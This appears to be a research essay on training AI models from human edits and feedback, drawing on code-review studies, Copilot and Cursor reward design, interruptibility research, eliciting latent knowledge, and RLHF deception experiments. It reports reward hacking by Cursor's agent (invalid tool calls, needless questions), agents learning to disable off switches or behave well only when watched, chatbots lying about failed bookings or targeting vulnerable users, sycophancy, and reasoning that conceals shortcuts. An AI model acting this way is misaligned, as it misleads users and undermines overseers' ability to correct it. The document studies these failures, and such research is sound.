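Even a good comment may not lead to a lasting improvement. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that the code's author may make only part of the fix, or someone may later undo it. To know whether a comment worked, a developer would have to follow the code through later versions.

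### How people review AI-written code

AI agents now submit pull requests, so more of the code under review is a model's draft. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 39,122 review comments on agents' pull requests in popular projects and found that people wrote only 28% of them, while agents wrote the rest. A model trained on all these comments would therefore learn mostly from agents' reviews. More than a quarter of the human comments gave an agent instructions rather than assessing the code.

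When people do review AI-written code, they seem to ask for more changes and fewer explanations. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. The code may be worse, or reviewers may feel more comfortable asking an agent for changes than asking a colleague. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, comments meant to clarify the code made up 31% of reviewers' feedback on human code but only 17% on agents' code. If reviewers write fewer of these comments, the log will contain less about why the code is the way it is.

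### How long AI-written code lasts

Programmers keep changing code after they approve it, and these later changes could make up for a hasty review. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 approved pull requests in 215 open-source projects. They checked whether anyone had changed or deleted each line by the end of 2025, at least five months after it was merged. The table gives the share of lines changed or deleted by then.

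| Who submitted the code | Each pull request counts equally | Each line counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| Supervised assistants, mainly Copilot and Codex | 24.1% | 23.3% |
| Devin, a more autonomous agent | 38.0% | 23.6% |

Devin's code did worse than people's by one way of counting and better by the other, largely because a single pull request contributed 42% of Devin's lines. The table also mixes projects with different habits. Within the same project, and with each pull request counting equally, programmers changed agents' lines at a rate about 17% lower than human lines. This difference came from the supervised assistants and was no longer statistically significant when each line counted equally.

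Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated their comparison in 88 ways to see how much the method mattered. For the supervised assistants, the method affected the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the conclusion depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that programmers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for the fact that lines in the same project often change together, only 3 of the 22 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

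The researchers inspected 325 agent pull requests and found that both the agent and a person had made substantial changes in 22% of them, and that a person had made all the substantial changes in another 6%. Some lines counted as agent code may therefore have lasted because a person corrected them before approval. The pull requests also date from before August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026.

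People made most of the later changes to agents' code by every count the researchers used, so these changes are a record of human edits. But only about 36% of the commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 33% for human code. Many of the others improved the code or added features. Code can also go unchanged because nobody uses it or because people are afraid to change it.

Whether someone later changes agent-written code seems to depend more on the code's surroundings than on how it is written. In *Will It Survive?*, a program that predicted which agent-written files someone would later change scored 0.70 when it used the code itself and 0.78 when it used only the file's size and recent changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who rewarded an agent for code that lasts would therefore be rewarding it partly for working in files that people rarely change.

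## Models that learn to predict and avoid edits

A model can lower its edit rate by working in files that people rarely change. It can also do better work, or write what the editor would have written, including the editor's mistakes. Or it can act in ways that keep people from making an edit or keep the log from counting it.

Suppose an email assistant drafts 100 replies a week, 60 of them routine and 40 difficult. Users edit 10 of the routine drafts and 20 of the difficult ones. The table shows how four changes could lower the edit rate.

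| Change | Drafts edited | Drafts in the log | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| The model checks the calendar and gets more dates right | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| The model adds the promises that users like to make but can't keep | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| The model stops drafting difficult replies | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| Difficult drafts fail with an error, and the log omits them | 10 | 60 | 17% |

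The two lowest edit rates come from changes that don't improve any draft. Training that rewards a low edit rate doesn't distinguish between the rows, so it can produce an edit-avoiding model in any of these ways. Still, predicting what people will change can be useful, and some companies do it deliberately.

### Adapting to warehouse workers

Workers in Alibaba's warehouses follow an algorithm's instructions on which items to pack in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that packing took longer as a result. In some cases the workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In others they couldn't follow the instructions exactly, or didn't want to, for example because a plan that fills a box to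 the last centimeter may take several attempts.

Workers who departed from the plan typically switched to a larger box. The researchers trained a program to predict which packages would lead to a switch, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

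The random assignment makes this strong evidence, but the 4.5% applies only to the targeted packages, and workers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of those. The packing time is a more important result than the switching rate, because prescribing a huge box for every order could also lower the switching rate but would waste cardboard.

A simple calculation shows when adapting is worthwhile. Suppose the algorithm can prescribe either the smaller box or the larger one. Let p be the chance that a worker given the smaller box switches, m the cost of the larger box's extra material, and t the cost of the time a switch takes. Prescribing the smaller box costs p(m + t) on average, and prescribing the larger one costs m. The larger box is the better instruction if

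$$p > \frac{m}{m + t}$$

If the material costs 1 cent and the lost time 3 cents, the threshold is 25%, so a package with a 29.5% chance of being switched should get the larger box. If both cost 1 cent, the threshold is 50%, and the algorithm should keep prescribing the smaller box even though workers will often ignore the prescription.

Adapting makes the most sense when the instruction is impractical, since a plan that people won't carry out doesn't save anything. When workers know more than the algorithm, it may be better to find out what they know. If they always switch boxes for a certain lamp, somebody may have entered its dimensions wrongly, and correcting the entry would fix the problem for every order.

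It also matters whether the company relies on people's changes to catch errors. At Alibaba, a wrong prediction wastes a little cardboard or time. A medical scribe program could predict which symptoms doctors tend to delete from a note, and leave them out. This would save time if the symptoms are irrelevant. But if doctors delete them out of haste, the program would omit them before a more careful doctor could decide to keep them.

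Adapting also reduces what a company can learn from its log. Once the algorithm prescribes the larger box, the company can't find out whether the worker would have managed with the smaller one. To keep its predictions up to date, the company has to continue giving some workers the original instructions, which the control group received in the experiment.

### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Code completion programs suggest code while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept a suggestion with a keystroke or ignore it. GitHub had evidence for treating acceptance as a sign of quality. Ziegler and colleagues at the company found that how productive Copilot users felt depended on how often they accepted suggestions, rather than on how long the accepted code lasted, though feeling productive can differ from being productive.

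GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimized Copilot for acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose users accept half of all 10-character suggestions and a quarter of all 80-character ones. The short suggestions have twice the acceptance rate, but each adds an average of 5 accepted characters, compared with 20 for each long one. GitHub therefore also began optimizing for the number of suggested characters that users accept and keep.

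But a longer suggestion can score better on this measure without being more useful. If a 40-character comment lengthens the 80-character suggestion to 120, and the acceptance rate drops to 22%, the average rises from 20 characters to about 26. An early version of Copilot's new model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote overlong completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in ways its designers didn't intend, but doesn't attribute it to the character count. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. The released model had a 12% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor, and users kept 20% more characters.

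Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses acceptance directly as a reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified version. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

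$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance of success is lower than that. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The calculation requires outputs from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to users. Releasing each one and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

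The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. GitHub reported a similar pattern for a different Copilot model, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The last column of the table is the change in suggestions shown times the change in acceptance rate, assuming both are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
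| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In the last three rows, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter, but users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The models mainly seem to have stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps users because unwanted suggestions are distracting, and GitHub's users had complained that there were too many. But a reader who saw only the acceptance rates might think the suggestions themselves had become much better.

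A rule like Cursor's can also suppress suggestions that users need. Suppose the model finds a rare security bug, but users accept such fixes only 20% of the time because they don't recognize the problem. The average reward for showing the fix is −0.05, so training discourages the model from showing it. Cursor's actual reward also takes a suggestion's size into account, but size is a poor measure of importance. For example, the discount error in the code review experiment takes one extra character to fix.

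A model may also do too little because of its training data rather than its rewards. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests from inside the company, and the model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. GitHub attributes this to the data, which showed finished changes without the steps that led to them. It got better results by training on recordings of volunteers as they edited.

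### Training a coding agent on users' reactions

Cursor also trains Composer on its users' reactions. Composer is an agent that can read files, run commands and change code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if its performance hasn't dropped.

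In a test with live users, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The first two gains are small, and faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Training on live reactions also produced two kinds of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward.

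Training encouraged broken calls even though they were discarded. Suppose ordinary attempts at a hard task earn −1 seven times out of ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of −0.4. Training then makes ordinary attempts less likely. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls, which receive no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

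The other hack was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and asking a question instead couldn't lower that part. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. If the chance of the user keeping the edit is q, the average reward for editing is 2q − 1, so asking scores better whenever q is below one half. As Composer learned to do this, the share of responses in which it edited anything fell sharply.

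Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but in the example a penalty of 0.2 for each question would help by lowering the threshold for editing from 50% to 40%. Asking is the right choice if the request is ambiguous, so the penalty shouldn't be so high that the model always guesses.

Cursor Tab also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, and in that case the company wanted the model to hold back. A programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing, but an agent that is asked to fix a bug and responds only with questions hasn't fixed it.

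Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but they argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward simply gets a higher score, but real users trying to get their work done will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

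The last step is true but doesn't help much, because a hack is possible only where the reward fails to capture what users want. The examples also support the rest of the argument only weakly. Cursor credits monitoring, not complaints, with catching the clarifying questions, and it doesn't explain how it found the broken calls. Monitoring can also work without real users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions. Staff noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and they added rewards to correct such behaviors.

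Real users probably expose hacks that annoy them. An agent that keeps asking needless questions will eventually get angry replies, which a simulation without people can't produce. But users can object only to what they notice, and most reviewers missed the discount error when it was in the last file. If an agent made its errors harder to spot, users would complain less and keep more of its code, so both of Cursor's measures would improve.

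Cursor now gets most reactions within an hour of an edit, but it expects future agents to work for several hours before they return to the user. It would then have fewer reactions to learn from, but users would be judging a complete result. That may make it harder for a model to score well by leaving work undone, though a larger result also takes longer to check.

### Which learning methods lead to avoiding interruption

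Researchers had studied a related problem in robots, which people may need to stop in an emergency. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its owner wants it to fetch them.

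Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn what it would have learned without the interruptions. They treat an interruption as an action that someone temporarily imposes on the robot, and compare two standard learning methods. Both estimate Q, the total reward that follows from an action. After each step, they move the old estimate toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

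Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took.

Suppose the discount factor γ is close to 1. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses the 1 even when someone shuts the robot down, so going outside keeps its value of about 1 and the robot keeps doing it. Sarsa averages the 1 and the 0 to get 0.5, and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions eventually stop affecting what Q-learning learns, and that the same is true of Sarsa if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

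The proof requires that interruptions still allow some exploration, because a robot that people always stop at the door can't learn what is outside. The data must also record the shutdown as an imposed action. If the shutdown is recorded as an effect of going outside, Q-learning will also arrive at 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that search directly for the behavior with the highest reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that such methods do take interruptions into account, because they score each way of behaving only by its total reward. In a small simulated world, an agent trained this way learned to disable its off switch, while a Q-learning agent did not. In another test, such an agent learned to behave well only in a supervisor's simulation, which is a step toward deceiving its evaluators.

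Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt tested a world with a bottle of whisky, which gave the agent a small reward but then made many of its moves random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because it ignored the random moves, just as it ignored the off switch, while the agent that disabled its off switch avoided the bottle.

Choosing Q-learning isn't enough to keep a model trained on edits from learning to avoid them. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the reward for carrying boxes is separate from the interruptions. A shop could keep them separate too by rewarding forecasts for matching sales and treating the planner's changes as interruptions. But if it rewards forecasts that the planner leaves alone, the planner's edits determine the reward, so the model can't learn the task while ignoring them.

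### Using interventions as the reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train a robot to avoid human interventions. A person watches the robot and takes over when it does something bad. The step just before each takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot gets more reward when it needs fewer takeovers.

The usual alternative is to train the robot to copy what the person does after taking over, much as supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy an editor's final version. But people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, copying the driver teaches the car to brake late and hard, while penalizing the takeover teaches it to avoid getting so close.

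The method relies on people intervening at the right moments. In the mathematical analysis, the person judges actions by a yardstick, which may be better than the person's own skill. The person usually steps in if, by that yardstick, their own action would beat the robot's by more than a margin δ, and rarely steps in otherwise. With V for expected total reward and V\* for the highest possible value, Luo and colleagues prove that

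$$V^* - V_{\text{robot}} \ \le\ \min\big(V^* - V_{\text{yardstick}},\ V^* - V_{\text{person}}\big) + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here V_yardstick is the reward for acting according to the yardstick, V_person is the reward for acting as the person does, and ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from either. The corresponding limit for copying includes only the gap between the best possible reward and V_person. Suppose the best possible score is 100, the person can control the robot only well enough to score 40, and acting according to their yardstick would score 95. Leaving aside the last term, which is the same kind of quantity in both limits, the robot falls short of the best score by at most 5 if it learns from the timing of interventions and by at most 60 if it copies the person.

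Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with simulated experts of varying skill. The table shows the results with the weakest experts. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. "Well-timed" experts intervened 95% of the time when the yardstick indicated they should, while "random" experts intervened regardless of what the robot did. The last column shows the scores when the robot copied the experts' corrections.

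| Task | Expert's own score | Well-timed interventions | Random interventions | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robotic hand | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

When the interventions were well timed, the robots far surpassed the experts who corrected them. Timing made a large difference on the first two tasks. On hopping, even random interventions led to a score of 75.1, though results varied a lot between runs. Random penalties don't show which actions are bad, so part of the success must come from something else, perhaps the data the robots started with. Luo and colleagues also found that the robots performed worse as the yardstick became less accurate.

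The method also worked with a real human operator. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters, and succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes. It unfolded a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. An operator can easily see whether the peg is in the hole, and the robot has no way to hide a failure.

Edits to text, forecasts and code meet these conditions less well. Tired planners, for example, accept forecasts they might have changed earlier in the meeting. The planner in the shop uses a faulty standard, so the method would settle at 110.

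The approach may suit cases where people agree on what is bad but not on how to fix it, as with the phrase that three professional writers each changed differently. A penalty would discourage the phrase without favoring any replacement.

A penalty for edits also wouldn't teach a scribe program to copy the potassium levels that doctors add to notes, but it would penalize the program for leaving out a number it couldn't have known. If the program happened to write a plausible number and a busy doctor left it in, the invented number would score 0, while the omission would score −1.

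## Whether training on edits teaches a model to deceive

Training on edits could teach a model to deceive the people who correct it if the reward favors an invented potassium level over a missing one. A model deceives its editors if it has learned to write something false because people tend to accept it, when it could have told them the truth or admitted that it didn't know. A forecasting model that copies the planner's 110 and has no better estimate of sales is wrong but not deceptive.

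The argument that training on edits leads to deception has four premises:

1. On some inputs, editors are consistently wrong or can't tell whether the draft is right.
2. A capable model can predict which inputs these are.
3. On those inputs, training on edits favors a model that follows the editor over one that is truthful.
4. The resulting model hides its errors from the people whose job is to catch them.

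The evidence from forecasting, clinical notes and code review supports the first premise well. The third premise is the weakest, because people who overlook an error will usually accept a correct statement too.

### A truthful reporter and one that simulates people

The reasoning behind the second and third premises is clearest in a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out one that seems to end well. But some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system could hardly predict what the camera would show in those cases without representing the tampering internally. The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions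 such as whether the diamond is still there.

They train the reporter on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. The direct translator puts what the system represents about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer. The two always agree in the simple cases, but if a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

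Mistakes in the training answers make the simulator fit the data better than the translator. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 30 wrong because a fake looked real. The translator disagrees with those 30 labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside to focus on a harder problem, which is that even if people never make a mistake, the two reporters fit the data equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

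The translator corresponds to a model that tracks the truth, and the simulator to one that imitates editors. A company with an edit log starts from a worse position than the vault's owners, who can choose to train only on questions that people answer with confidence. The log contains whatever drafts people received, including ones they couldn't judge. It also contains text they didn't bother to change, so a model that fits the log perfectly would simulate their haste as well as their beliefs.

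### Whether a model can predict its editors' mistakes

Editors are usually right, which is a stronger objection to the argument than it may seem. If their mistakes were random, the truth would still be the best guess on every input, and a model would gain nothing by departing from it.

The argument therefore depends on mistakes clustering, and even then reviewers have to miss an error fairly often before it changes a model's most likely output. In the simulation with patient messages, physicians sent fewer than half of the flawed drafts unedited. If they properly fixed the rest, a model that always wrote the most common final version would still get those replies right. In the code review experiment, most participants missed the discount error when it was in the last file, so the most common final version in that case contains the bug. A model that samples its outputs would reproduce both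 kinds of error some of the time.

Another objection is that telling the truth may be easier to learn than simulating editors, because a simulation has to capture how the editors see the facts, including their blind spots, and not just the facts themselves. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to be truthful, since the system already represents what is happening in the vault and only has to put it into words.

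Putting what the system knows into words may be the hard part, though. The system might keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms like "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator has to connect the two for every concept people ask about, whereas the simulator needs only the predicted video and a model of how people interpret videos.

Christiano and colleagues look for training rules that would favor the translator. One idea is to penalize reporters that would work equally well with many different prediction systems. This would penalize the simulator, which looks only at the video, but not the translator, which depends on how one particular system represents the world. But a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by checking which system it is attached to and giving nonsensical answers for any other. The researchers found a possible failure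 for every rule they tried, though their standard was demanding, since a single conceivable failure was enough to reject a rule. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50%. The thought experiment shows that nothing guarantees a truthful model, but it doesn't show that an untruthful one is likely.

The simplicity argument probably helps less with edit logs than with the vault, because editors' habits, such as adding 10 every week, can be easier to learn than the facts. The planners that Franses and Legerstee studied and Alibaba's warehouse workers were both partly predictable. A model may also have to learn its editors' blind spots just to predict what they will write.

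### When an error does better than the truth

Even if a model could predict every mistake its editors will miss, making those mistakes may not reduce the number of edits. Suppose a doctor clearly says "500 milligrams" during a visit. If the doctor is busy, they might overlook a wrong dose in the draft, but they will almost certainly accept the right one, so a model trained to avoid edits should write the right one.

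The table adds a second case, in which a cough drowns out the dose. The invented percentages show the share of drafts in which the doctor changes the dose.

| What the draft contains | Dose audible | Dose inaudible |
|---|---|---|
| The correct dose | 2% | The program can't know it |
| A plausible guess | 30% | 30% |
| A note that the dose is missing | 95% | 95% |

An accurate draft easily gets the best result when the dose is audible to the program. When it isn't, the honest draft leaves the dose blank and gets the worst result, because the doctor always has to fill in the number. Training by imitation also steers the model away from leaving the blank, as it did with the potassium levels.

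Training also favors the false output if editors reject the truth, as the planner in the shop does with a correct forecast of 100. So the third premise holds when editors don't want the truth, or when the model can't find it and people dislike being told that. The premise fails in the much more common case where the model can find the truth and the editor accepts it.

The consequences of a false output affect training only if somebody records them and connects them to the draft, which is much easier for sales forecasts than for clinical notes. A shop that relied on a false forecast will have unsold stock, and a patient's next doctor may question a wrong dose. But by the time the error comes to light, training may already have rewarded the model for it.

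### Copying editors and influencing them

The risk of deception also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the target texts are fixed before training begins, so the loss doesn't depend on how an editor would react to new outputs. The model can inherit its editors' blind spots, but it isn't rewarded for finding new ones or for making the editors less careful.

Reinforcement learning does apply such pressure, because it reinforces the new drafts that people leave unedited. If doctors check confident sentences less often than hesitant ones, the model will learn to sound confident. If the reward also covers later drafts, a model could in principle gain by first winning an editor's trust, much as ten correct suggestions made radiologists more likely to follow wrong ones. So far, the documented reward hacks from live training on users' reactions, such as the unnecessary questions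 Cursor's agent asked, have avoided penalties rather than misled anyone.

The closest experiments on influence used ratings instead of edits. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one test, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ignore the error, or to ask whether a trip to New York was wise given the weather. It had no honest way to complete the booking, just as the scribe program has no honest way to supply a dose that was inaudible.

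In another test, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, but the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice, which gets a slightly higher average reward than advising everyone well. Suppose the 2% rate encouragement at 1 and good advice at −1, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96, while giving each group what it wants averages 1. A model can get the higher reward only if it can tell the groups apart. The chatbot did this using descriptions of the users' character and past behavior, and the result held even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

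Two remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. Adding safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

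Williams and colleagues also tried a variant of expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best-rated outputs, and found similar results in early experiments. Each round of expert iteration is imitation, but the ratings determine which outputs the model imitates. A company that fine-tunes on drafts that people left unedited, releases the new model and repeats the process is doing something very similar, so it can't assume its training is safe just because each round is imitation.

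The experiments provide less evidence about long relationships because the conversations had only one or two exchanges. With up to ten, training became too unstable to produce a clear increase in harmful behavior. The researchers also concede that some of the simulated users' reactions were unrealistic. A doctor who was present at the visit is also harder to mislead about it than a customer who can't see the booking system.

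In one respect, edit logs look riskier than the usual training with paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will rate its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. But an email assistant can identify the user it is writing for, and a scribe program may draft notes for the same doctor every day. If one doctor in fifty never checks medication lists, the program could learn to be careless only with that doctor's lists, and averages across all doctors would barely change.

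### Errors that pass inspection

The fourth premise is about what happens to the errors. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 100 errors, and editors notice 60 of them. A new model that avoids those 60 and still makes the other 40 has learned which errors its editors miss, but it is still better than the old model. The editors miss 40 errors, as they did before. The log will now show no errors, which may tempt people to stop checking, but the training hasn't hidden any errors that the editors used to notice.

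If the new model instead made 10 noticeable errors and 70 that editors miss, more errors would reach readers even though the log contained fewer corrections. The fourth premise holds only if training makes errors harder to see, as well as removing the ones people can see.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model against an automatic judge that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They then hired 35 people with reading experience and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. Each person had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for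 correct judgments.

For the questions, the researchers tried two judges, one trained on evaluations of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded passing each program's two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests of their own. The table shows how often people accepted outputs. The last two columns cover only cases where the models were wrong both before and after training.

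| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized judge | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general judge | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely increased. The people judging programs spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't slacking. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests. These programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so students had to depend on the tests. On the questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more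 convincing evidence.

Serious problems with the story questions weaken the support these results give to the fourth premise. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut each story so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The automatic judge never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

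They then used a newer model, gave it and the judge the whole story, and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas before it had fallen as the reward rose. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They reran only the version with the general judge and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they haven't shown how people would react to the corrected model. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

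*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend both choices. They argue that shortened inputs are common outside the richest labs, and that a judge without the story is like a person who has no time to check a long source.

The critics are right that the first experiment doesn't represent ordinary training, in which developers try to give the model what it needs. Together, though, the original and corrected experiments fit the pattern of the inaudible dose. The model could raise its score only through persuasion when neither it nor the judge could find the right answer, but it mostly learned to find the answer when that was possible. Wen and colleagues similarly found that models they trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong.

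In many edit logs, the model lacked some of the facts and the editor had little time to check the draft. A medical scribe program, for example, has the recording but not the blood results, and its editor may have ten other notes to sign. Still, correcting a draft, unlike accepting or rejecting it, shows what the text should have said. This gives the model a way to improve that a reward for sounding right doesn't. Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback of this kind would make models less misleading.

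### When real users preferred flattery

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that training on users' approval has already gone wrong in real products. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

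Before release, the update did well on automatic tests of behavior, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The trial couldn't expose the model's flattery, because users who like flattery will approve of it both in training and in a test. A company would repeat this mistake if it trained a model on edits and then judged the new version by how little people edited it.

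The case is weaker as evidence of deception, because the flattery was in plain view and OpenAI knew within days that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Clicking a thumb is also easier than editing, and people usually edit a text because they are going to use it. Ana has no use for an email to Jack that flatters Ana, but a manager may be happy to leave a flattering summary of the team's results unchanged.

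### Edits that remove an admission

A model can also become less open without anyone preferring a false statement. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The model began to mention shortcuts less but didn't take fewer of them.

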